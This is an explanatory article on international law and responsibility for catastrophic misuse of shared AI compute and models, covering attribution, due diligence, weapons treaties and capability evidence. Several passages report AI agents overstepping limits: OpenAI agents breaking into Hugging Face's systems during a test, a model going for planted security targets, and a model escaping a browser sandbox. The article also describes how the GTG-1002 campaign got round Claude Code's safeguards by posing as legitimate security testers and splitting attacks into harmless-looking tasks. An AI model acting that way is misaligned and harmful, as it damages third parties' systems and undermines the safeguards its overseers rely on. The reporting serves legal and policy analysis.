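# International responsibility for preventing catastrophic misuse of shared AI compute and models

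## What is being shared, and what could go wrong?

The most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and people routinely use both from abroad. Someone in country A could rent chips in country B from a company incorporated in country C, run a model trained by a developer in country D, and use it to shut down hospitals in country E. Five states and several companies would then be connected to the attack. International responsibility for preventing catastrophic misuse of AI is the question of which of them should have prevented it, which must help to stop it, and who pays for the damage. The answers are spread across old rules of international law, new statutes on AI, promises by governments and companies, and proposals not yet adopted.

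In the example, C and D are *home states* because the companies are incorporated or run there. B is the *host state* because the chips are located there, and E is the *injured state*. *Compute* means the chips and the processing they deliver, and a *compute provider* is any company or public body that rents out compute or grants access to it.

### How a model is made and run

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or *weights*. The weights start out random. The developer feeds the network a piece of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes thousands of chips weeks or months, so only a few companies, called *frontier developers*, train models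 close to the most capable of their time. Further rounds of training reward particular behaviour, such as solving programming problems or refusing to help with a weapon.

The finished model is a file of numbers called weights. To run it, someone loads the file into the chips' memory and enters a request, and the chips compute the answer one fragment at a time. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, often a single server. The learned refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so anyone who has the file can train them away at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers add other safeguards outside the file, such as smaller models called classifiers that scan requests and answers for signs of danger, but these work only on servers the developer controls.

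### Three senses of "shared"

People most often share AI resources by renting them. *Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of machines, which customers can get without dealing with a person. One physical machine runs several virtual machines for different customers. The provider keeps their data separate, and they generally don't know about each other. A customer can rent a bare virtual machine and install any software on it, or rent finished software and use it over the internet. A *hosted model* is finished software of this kind. Its weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. A customer who rents a bare machine chooses which model to run, and may choose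 one whose safeguards they have already removed.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model file on the internet. Anyone with enough compute can then copy, alter and run it, and no one can recall the copies. In cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in a later round.

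Finally, states own compute jointly. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to a European joint undertaking that financed it with a consortium of countries, and researchers from many of those countries use it. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli mention a related arrangement, the "community cloud", which agencies of allied governments might run for their shared needs. Because public bodies decide who gets access in these arrangements, the states involved are in a different position from a state that only regulates a private provider. Where several states own the machine, it is less clear whose decision an allocation of computing time is.

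### Who can see it, and who can stop it?

Between the factory and the person at the keyboard stand several parties, each with a partial view.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers, and the number and type of chips | Further sales and support; ordinarily nothing on a chip already sold |
| Data-centre owner | Who leases the halls, how much power they draw, who enters | Power and physical access, for a whole hall more easily than for one tenant's job |
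| Compute provider | Account and payment details, number of chips, duration, patterns of network traffic; usually not the content of the work | One customer's machines or account |
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests and answers, and the accounts of its direct customers | One request, one account, or the whole model |
| Deploying business, which builds a product on another company's model | Its own customers and what they ask for | Its own customers' access |
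| User | The purpose | The act itself |

Only the user knows for certain what the compute or model is being used for. The compute provider knows who is paying and how much computing they do, but usually not what they are computing. The developer of a hosted model sees the content of each request, but may not know who sent it if it came through another business's product. The developer of an open-weight model is no longer involved after the download, which leaves the compute provider as the last party that could notice misuse or intervene. If users run the model on their own chips, there is no compute provider either.

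Some companies fit into several rows. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out compute and trains models, so it could in principle combine several of these views, while a small developer that rents everything from others could not. A provider that leases machines to a reseller may never learn the final customer's name.

### Misuse, and harm that nobody intended

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI can do damage. Misuse is intentional use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Accidental risk comes from the unintended effects of an intended use, and structural risk from the effects of AI on society at large. For the purposes of international responsibility, *catastrophic misuse* is deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large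 scale, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. This is much narrower than the paper's definition of misuse, which also covers a faked recording in an election campaign. It is wider in one respect, because it includes a government using a model it built to attack its neighbour, where the harm is much the same whether or not the model's creator intended that use.

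Harm by an AI agent acting against its instructions is a separate problem from misuse. An *agent* is a model with access to tools that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's safety statement on its model GPT-6 Astra, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two pathways to harm, which the company measures with different tests. To test for misuse, OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI set extremely hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards,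 Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the same distinction before the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three separate threats. The distinction affects which safeguards work. Checking customers' identities may catch a terrorist, but it is useless against an AI agent inside its developer's own laboratory. Being able to shut off access quickly helps in both cases.

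### What "responsible" can mean

Country E, with its hospitals down, might hold others responsible in several senses, and they do not come to the same thing.

*State responsibility* is the set of legal consequences for a state that has broken an international obligation. E would have to show either that the attack counts as the act of a particular state (*attribution*) or that a state failed in a duty of its own. That duty would usually be *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable measures against harm to other states. A state that took such measures has not broken this duty, even if the harm still occurred.

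*Liability* is the duty to pay for damage. It mostly arises under national law and can fall on companies and individuals as well as states. It may exist even where no one broke a rule. A *political commitment* is a public promise by a government or company that no court will enforce. A government or company that breaks one loses trust and perhaps votes or customers. *Moral responsibility* concerns what someone ought to have done, given what they knew and could have prevented. No tribunal rules on it, but many of the arguments for new law are based on it.

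Fault and legal liability do not always go together. The compute provider in C may have broken a promise to screen its customers and still owe E nothing in law. Under strict liability, it might have to pay even if it had screened every customer carefully.

The duties also differ by time. *Prevention* covers duties before any misuse happens, such as testing a model or checking a customer. *Intervention* covers duties while the misuse is under way, such as cutting off the account, warning E and preserving the records. *Recovery* covers duties afterwards, such as restoring the hospitals' computers and paying compensation. The party best able to carry out one of these duties is often poorly equipped for another. B's police can enter the data centre immediately, but B may have had no reason to inspect it before. The developer in D may have the money to pay compensation but, if the model was open-weight,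 no way to stop the misuse.

### How dangerous are the models?

How much all this should demand of anyone depends on what the models can do in the wrong hands, and the evidence is uneven.

In biology, the best-controlled study found that chatbots gave novices little help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing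 cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to measure the effect on the whole workflow with any precision. The confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. There were signs that the chatbots helped modestly with individual steps. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the chatbot group got through, and Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model to estimate a 1.4-fold advantage on a typical task, though the range again includes no effect. The chatbots often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is not evidence about trained biologists, whom the trial did not recruit,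 and it is only weak evidence about models a year newer.

The greatest worry now seems to be misuse by trained people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need for a *novel* weapon of that kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Its strongest single piece of evidence on CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist.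 Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

However, no team worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show that the specialists would have won without it, and the time saved is the graders' guess. In a separate trial, five teams of three drew up catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also did not test the designs in a laboratory. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching those capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, so keeping a model hosted depends on its owner's ability to protect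 them.

In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. They complained that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May, which is a fair criticism given how close the judgement was.

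The evidence is stronger for computer attacks, because testers can run a model on a simulated network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. AISI built a simulation of a company's network with a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

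The simulated networks were small. The attacker started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The UK government made the broader point in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

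OpenAI made a stronger claim about Astra on 1 September 2026, when it announced that the model was its first to reach the company's Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI released Astra two days later with strengthened protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

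An outside test supports the general direction of this finding more than its exact wording. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several unknown flaws in widely used products. But Astra solved none of the hardest class of challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have chosen different targets or meant different things by "hardened". In any case, OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it, and the two systems it describes are fewer than "many" suggests.

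The strongest evidence concerns networks with weak defences, which a poorly funded hospital is likely to have. The injured state in a first serious case may well have no frontier developer or large compute provider under its jurisdiction that it could order to cut the attacker off, so it would have to ask another state to act.

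## When does a state answer for private misuse of AI?

A state that asks another to cut off an attacker's access to AI compute or models has a stronger case if it can show that the other state has broken international law, or will break it by doing nothing. When the attacker is a private person, it is hard to prove that the attack is legally attributable to the other state. The requesting state can argue instead that the other state failed to prevent the attack, but governments disagree about how far the rules on prevention extend.

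### Acts that count as the state's own

The tests for attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts generally treat them as customary law, which is unwritten law formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

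The easy cases concern officials. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, whether the organ is a ministry, a court, an army unit or a provincial police force. Article 5 does the same for people and companies outside the government whom the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a firm that guards prisoners, as long as they are acting in that role. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even if an organ disobeyed its orders, for example if an army's hackers shut down a hospital they had been told to leave alone.

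Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák, a legal scholar who has studied how the article applies to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are separate tests and that meeting any one of them is enough. Most of the litigation has been about control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, who were rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. It held the United States responsible for the rebels' acts only in individual instances where it had actually taken part and given directions, and found that their general dependence on American support was not enough.

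In the *Tadić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control". This required the state to have helped plan and supervise military operations; paying for and equipping the fighters was not enough. The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the two tests, since the tribunal was judging an individual and deciding which laws of war applied, and the ICJ kept its stricter test in 2007. A government that wants to use hackers without answering for them therefore has an incentive to pay them and keep its instructions vague.

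Finally, under Article 11 a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. The classic case is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that from then on it was an act of the Iranian state. A minister's praise for a cyberattack is not enough to meet this test.

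Under these tests, a crime by an ordinary customer is almost never an act of the state, and neither is the carelessness of the company that served the customer. Incorporation in the state, a licence from its regulator, or even state ownership is not enough by itself. This is sensible, because if incorporation were enough, the United States would answer for every intrusion by anyone with an account at an American AI company, and it would have to control private life much more closely to protect itself.

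A state comes closer to answering for private misuse when it runs the supercomputer involved. A public body's grant of computing time is an official act, but what the user then does with that time is not. Article 16, on aid or assistance, covers only a state that knowingly helps another state to do wrong, so it would not cover a public body that knowingly gave computing time to a private gang.

### Trying the tests on a real campaign

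In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the operators GTG-1002. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software broke each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to intrusion, using stolen credentials and choosing which data to take. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

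Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press article. But "state-sponsored" is a security-industry term that covers relationships the law treats very differently. If the operators were Chinese intelligence officers, China is responsible for everything they did in that role. If they were contractors acting on a ministry's instructions to break into these targets, China is responsible under Article 8. If they chose their own targets and later sold the results to the state, the payments alone would not make China responsible for the intrusions.

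Anthropic published no evidence that would settle which of these is true. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. That fits either an intelligence service or a contractor. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, which would seldom reveal a chain of command. The accusation may well be correct, but it is still far from proof that a court could rely on.

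Article 8 is about persons, and a model is not a legal person, so the question is always who set it to work and on whose behalf, even when the model acts largely on its own. The human approvals in GTG-1002 make this fairly easy to answer. It would be harder if an agent went beyond anything its operators had chosen. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity writing in March 2026, argues that a state which deploys AI for cyber operations should answer for the reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not it intended them. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can be responsible even before deployment, if it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with the state's obligations. Both arguments are mainly about governments' own systems, so they are of little help to a state attacked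 by a private customer.

Even if the victims' governments could prove that the campaign was attributable to a state, they would also have to show that it breached that state's international obligations. No treaty bans peacetime spying as such, and states disagree about whether copying data from a foreign network violates sovereignty. An attack that shut down hospitals would be much easier to call unlawful. Nothing suggests that the United States, Anthropic's home state, instructed or controlled anyone in the campaign, so if it were responsible for anything, it would be for failing to prevent the misuse.

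### Failing to prevent

Arguments about prevention rely mainly on three cases. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a private company's smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible, without requiring proof that the company was an agent of Canada. It said that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

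The award concerned pollution, so it may not be a good precedent for country D and its AI developer. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) explains that a customary rule on cross-border environmental harm developed from the award, and that it is unclear whether the rule extends to every hazardous activity. The facts also differ, because the fumes were a by-product of the smelter's normal business and came from a known source, while a cyberattack with a rented model is a crime by a customer who is trying to hide.

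*Corfu Channel* (1949) is a closer precedent for private misuse of AI. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and many sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, so it argued that Albania must at least have known about them. The ICJ agreed and found that Albania should have warned the ships. The court relied on the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

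In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But since the victim state usually can't investigate on another state's soil, it may rely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court inferred that Albania knew about the minefield because it had been watching the channel closely, and no one could have laid mines so near its coast without its lookouts noticing.

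That inference is much weaker for a data centre. A customer preparing an attack usually looks like thousands of other customers, even to the compute provider. Country E would have a better case if someone had warned B, or if B's law required providers to report suspicious customers and B had received a report. If responsibility depends on actual knowledge, states therefore have a reason not to build such a reporting system, because injured states could use the reports as evidence against them.

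In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) the ICJ held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, but not for the genocide itself. The court found that the Bosnian Serb forces who committed it were neither organs of Serbia nor acting under its instructions or effective control at Srebrenica. But Serbia had strong influence over those forces and had not shown that it did anything to stop them, so it had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. That duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Like due diligence, it requires a state to try to prevent the harm, and how much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who might act.

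A test based on influence would suit hosted AI models well, since D can order its developer to close an account wherever the user is. But the court was interpreting one treaty, and it expressly declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so lax safeguards in D would not put it in breach until somebody exploited them.

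### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have argued for years about whether a duty of this kind binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm, 13(c), that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. A second group added in 2021 that, under this norm, a state should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity.

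Norm 13(c) covers internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states can commit, so a lone criminal's attack might seem to fall outside it. The 2015 report elsewhere calls on states to keep non-state actors from committing "such acts" on their territory, which shows that the experts meant to cover private attacks but doesn't fully resolve the problem. France answers it more neatly by asking whether the operation would have violated another state's sovereignty if the territorial state had carried it out itself.

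By 2023, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, more than 25 states had described due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. They included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential restatement of the law by independent experts, also treats due diligence as binding in Rules 6 and 7. Argentina and Israel denied that there was a binding rule, New Zealand was "not yet convinced", and the United Kingdom and the United States found too little evidence of state practice. Canada reserved its position.

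Supporters of a state duty to prevent such misuse mostly cite *Corfu Channel*. They argue that a state with the right to govern its territory must also keep it from becoming a base for attacks on others. Critics reply that the judgment's statement of this duty is weak support. Albania had conceded the point, so nobody argued it before the court, and the case concerned the established right of ships to pass. The critics also want evidence that states act as if the duty binds them. Leaked documents suggest that states have sometimes known of malicious activity and left it alone to protect their own intelligence methods.

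Supporters disagree about what the duty requires. New Zealand would accept a duty only if it applied when a state actually knew of the harmful operation, while Japan says the duty arises at least when another state has given credible notification. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland, like the Tallinn experts, think it is enough that the state should have known. The Tallinn experts rejected any duty to monitor networks in advance. They limited the rule to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state, and required only reasonable measures to end them. Other scholars want states to have laws, monitoring and an emergency response team in place beforehand. Critics fear that authoritarian governments would use a legal duty to monitor as an excuse for surveillance.

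States disagree least about what is required of a state that has received a credible warning. Even the United States has said that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address" it, though as a matter of policy, not law. If the duty is legally binding, the injured state can accuse the other of a breach and, in the view of France and Switzerland, among others, respond with countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful). Japan adds that the injured state could base a claim on the duty even where no one can prove that the activity is attributable to a state. If GTG-1002 was a private gang operating from China with the authorities' knowledge, the case against China would rest on this duty. The United States had good reason to act once Anthropic alerted the authorities, but by then the company was already closing the accounts.

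The duty, if it exists, also fits some AI cases badly because it is usually worded in terms of a state's *territory*. That wording would naturally cover B, where the chips are, and Australia's statement expressly includes activity merely "routed through" a state. But if D's developer runs its model on B's chips for a customer in A, nobody has used D's territory for the attack, even though D may be the only state that can order the developer to withdraw the model. Environmental law handles this better because it covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control as well as those on its territory, but only Costa Rica and Norway had included that principle in their statements on cyberspace.

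There is a credible argument that B must act when it knows of a serious attack, but only a weak one that international law already requires it to look for attacks. Most leading frontier developers are based in the United States, which rejects the binding rule altogether. The ICJ could settle the question, but it can only hear a case between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

### Weapons: firmer rules, narrower reach

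States don't need to rely on general duties for biological and chemical weapons, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every member state to specific ones. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use these weapons, and forbid others to assist or finance them. They must also set up domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls on related materials. A state without such laws is in breach even if nobody has built a weapon.

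The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds only its parties, but nearly every state is one. Article I forbids them to develop, produce or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment to deliver them for hostile purposes. Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the same conduct on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The convention has no inspectorate, but a party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

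Someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help falls squarely under these rules, and the state where the laboratory stands must have criminalised the work and must try to prevent it. The model is a different matter. It isn't a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery device, and nearly all its uses are peaceful. Under Article III parties may not assist any "State, group of States or international organizations" to make biological weapons, a list that leaves out private people. (The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter here, since it forbids its parties to assist *anyone*.)

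Resolution 1540 covers assistance to private actors. A company that knowingly tuned a model to design toxins for a terrorist group would clearly be assisting that group. But criminal laws on assistance generally require knowledge or intent, and a developer whose filters missed a dangerous request had neither. The resolution also requires states to control related materials. These include technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it or it is on a national control list. A state can therefore bring a model under the resolution by listing it. Until some list covers the model, the resolution doesn't clearly require any control of it.

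Resolution 1540 can arguably be read more broadly, because the duty to prevent proliferation is general and related materials are only one example of what states must control. When Anthropic treats its own model as able to give significant help to a novice with basic training, its home state can hardly claim to be unaware of the problem. I think this broader reading is plausible, but no stronger than that.

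None of this applies to computer attacks. The nearest rule is Resolution 1373 of 2001, which requires states to suppress the financing and preparation of terrorist acts on their territory. It would cover terrorists who rent chips to plan an attack on a power grid, but not ordinary extortionists.

### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a general duty to regulate AI. They are concerned with human extinction, chiefly through loss of control, and not with misuse. If their argument works, however, it would supply much of what the cyber debate has failed to establish. It goes roughly as follows:

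1. Many experts think that AI might cause human extinction, but there is no scientific consensus on whether the threat is real.
2. International law has a principle for such cases. Under the *precautionary principle*, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. It began in environmental law but has since spread to public health and hazardous technology.
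3. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit it. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal tied precaution to due diligence, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life, which binds all states, includes a duty to protect people from threats, among them threats from private companies. Human rights bodies have read precaution into this duty.
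5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and put laws and supervision in place to reduce it.

The second step is contestable, and Druzin and colleagues cite the authorities against it in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. One scholar they cite limits precaution to the environment. The treaties they rely on show that states have accepted precaution separately for ozone, chemicals and modified organisms, which could just as well mean that states have to agree to it for each new subject.

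The third step has a similar weakness, because the seabed chamber was dealing with states that sponsor mining companies under a treaty. Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies restrictions without requiring them. That reading is easier to defend, and a host state that cut off risky foreign customers could use it to answer complaints under trade law.

The right-to-life argument depends heavily on a 2019 commentary by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under it, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and they can violate the right even if nobody dies. But the Committee's commentaries do not bind states, and this one endorses precaution only for environmental harm. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15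 years ahead, as the article reports, but it found no violation of the right to life.

The European cases on dangerous activities are harder to apply to misuse because they concern hazards such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Where the danger is a criminal attack on particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. General awareness that some customer might one day misuse a model would not meet that test.

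The argument looks weakest to me when the harm crosses a border. The Covenant obliges a state to protect people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the patients in E's hospitals are not in D. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad that originates on its territory. They think this clearly applies to AI too. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend states' duties in this way in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The argument is stronger when D's own residents bring it against D, and safeguards that D adopted for them would also protect people in E.

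Foreseeability is easier to establish for misuse than for extinction. Testers have measured what models can do in simulated cyberattacks, so a court could find the threat reasonably foreseeable without relying on the precautionary principle. That finding wouldn't answer John McGinnis's objection, which Druzin and colleagues discuss, that regulation would sacrifice sure benefits to avert speculative harms. They reply that the law requires cost-effective measures, not a full weighing of costs against benefits, and that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, makes an exception for catastrophes. This reply is fair for extinction but less convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders use the same models and a badly chosen restriction could itself cause deaths.

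A court that accepted every step of this argument would still leave states wide discretion in how to meet the duty. The European cases require rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, but do not prescribe their content. A state with no law on dangerous models would be much more likely to breach such a duty than a state with a weak law.

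## What must a state do to prevent cross-border harm?

States may owe one another a duty to prevent serious harm by private users of AI, although several deny such a duty for cyberattacks. If the duty exists, governments need to know which measures count as reasonable, and courts need a standard for judging them. The most detailed list of measures comes from the law on dangerous industry. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describe what a state should do before it allows an activity that could seriously harm another country.

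The International Law Commission's Articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the text through the Commission, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of it. The Commission's web page on the project's history, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty that grew out of it. Some of the content still binds states because courts treat it as customary law in environmental disputes.

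### Which activities the Articles cover

The Articles apply to an activity if international law does not prohibit it, it takes place on a state's territory or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control, it carries a risk of significant harm in another state, and that harm would result from the activity's physical consequences.

AI meets the first three fairly easily. Training a model and renting out chips are lawful. The Commission measures risk by the probability and size of the harm together, so a small chance of disaster is enough. It also considers what a properly informed observer would have seen, so country D, the developer's home state, could not excuse itself by saying that its officials had not read the test results. An activity can also become risky after it has started. The Commission gives the example of an earthquake weakening a safe reservoir, and adds that new scientific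 knowledge can have the same effect. By that reasoning, a model that looked harmless at release would need to be reassessed once testers found that it could take over a company's network.

The second condition helps fill a gap in the cyber norms, which mostly refer only to territory. Under the Articles, territorial jurisdiction prevails when states' claims to jurisdiction compete, but states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply, jointly if appropriate. Which state is responsible then depends largely on how the "activity" is defined. If it is running a model on chips in B, B's jurisdiction prevails because it is the host state, though it may know nothing about the model. If the activity is developing and selling the model, it takes place in D. It seems more sensible to treat these as two activities and hold each state responsible for the one it can control.

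The condition about physical consequences is much harder to meet. The Commission adopted it to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that causes a recession in a neighbouring state. That purpose does not exclude software, and an attack that stops a hospital's ventilators injures people physically. But the commentary also requires the harm to result from a physical quality of the activity. A data centre has physical qualities, such as heat and noise, but they do not cause E's hospitals to lose their computers.

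The Commission's own example makes it harder to apply the Articles to misuse. It says that stockpiling weapons does not have the consequence that someone will use them in war, although the explosives do carry a risk of accident. A criminal's use of a model resembles the use of weapons in war, while an AI agent that breaks out of a test and damages foreign systems is more like the accident. The Articles may therefore fit loss of control better than misuse. In a June 2001 draft, the International Law Commission (2001) had gone further and required that the harm follow "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". The final version contains neither phrase, which leaves some room to argue that a criminal's intervening choice does not break the link between the activity and the harm, but it keeps the weapons example, which weakens that argument.

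The commentary also contains a better precedent for deliberate misuse. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to destroy Northern merchant ships. Britain argued before the tribunal hearing the American claims that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The two countries had agreed by treaty on the rules for that case, so it does not establish a general duty. But it does show that where a duty of diligence exists, a gap in a state's own statutes is a poor defence for failing to meet it.

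The Articles probably do not govern the misuse of AI directly, but they are still the best available description of what a diligent state does. A court that based the duty on another source, such as *Corfu Channel*, would likely consult them.

### Permission and testing

Article 6 obliges the state to require its permission before anyone begins a hazardous activity or makes a major change to one. Existing activities need permission too, after a suitable period for adjustment. If an operator breaks the conditions of its permission, the state must act, and must withdraw the permission if necessary.

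D would therefore need a system for approving models that could do serious harm abroad, though it could choose the form. A much more capable version of a model would count as a major change. Publishing the weights of a model previously kept on its developer's servers would surely count as well. The decision made before publication matters more than any later sanction, because withdrawing permission does not remove the copies already in circulation.

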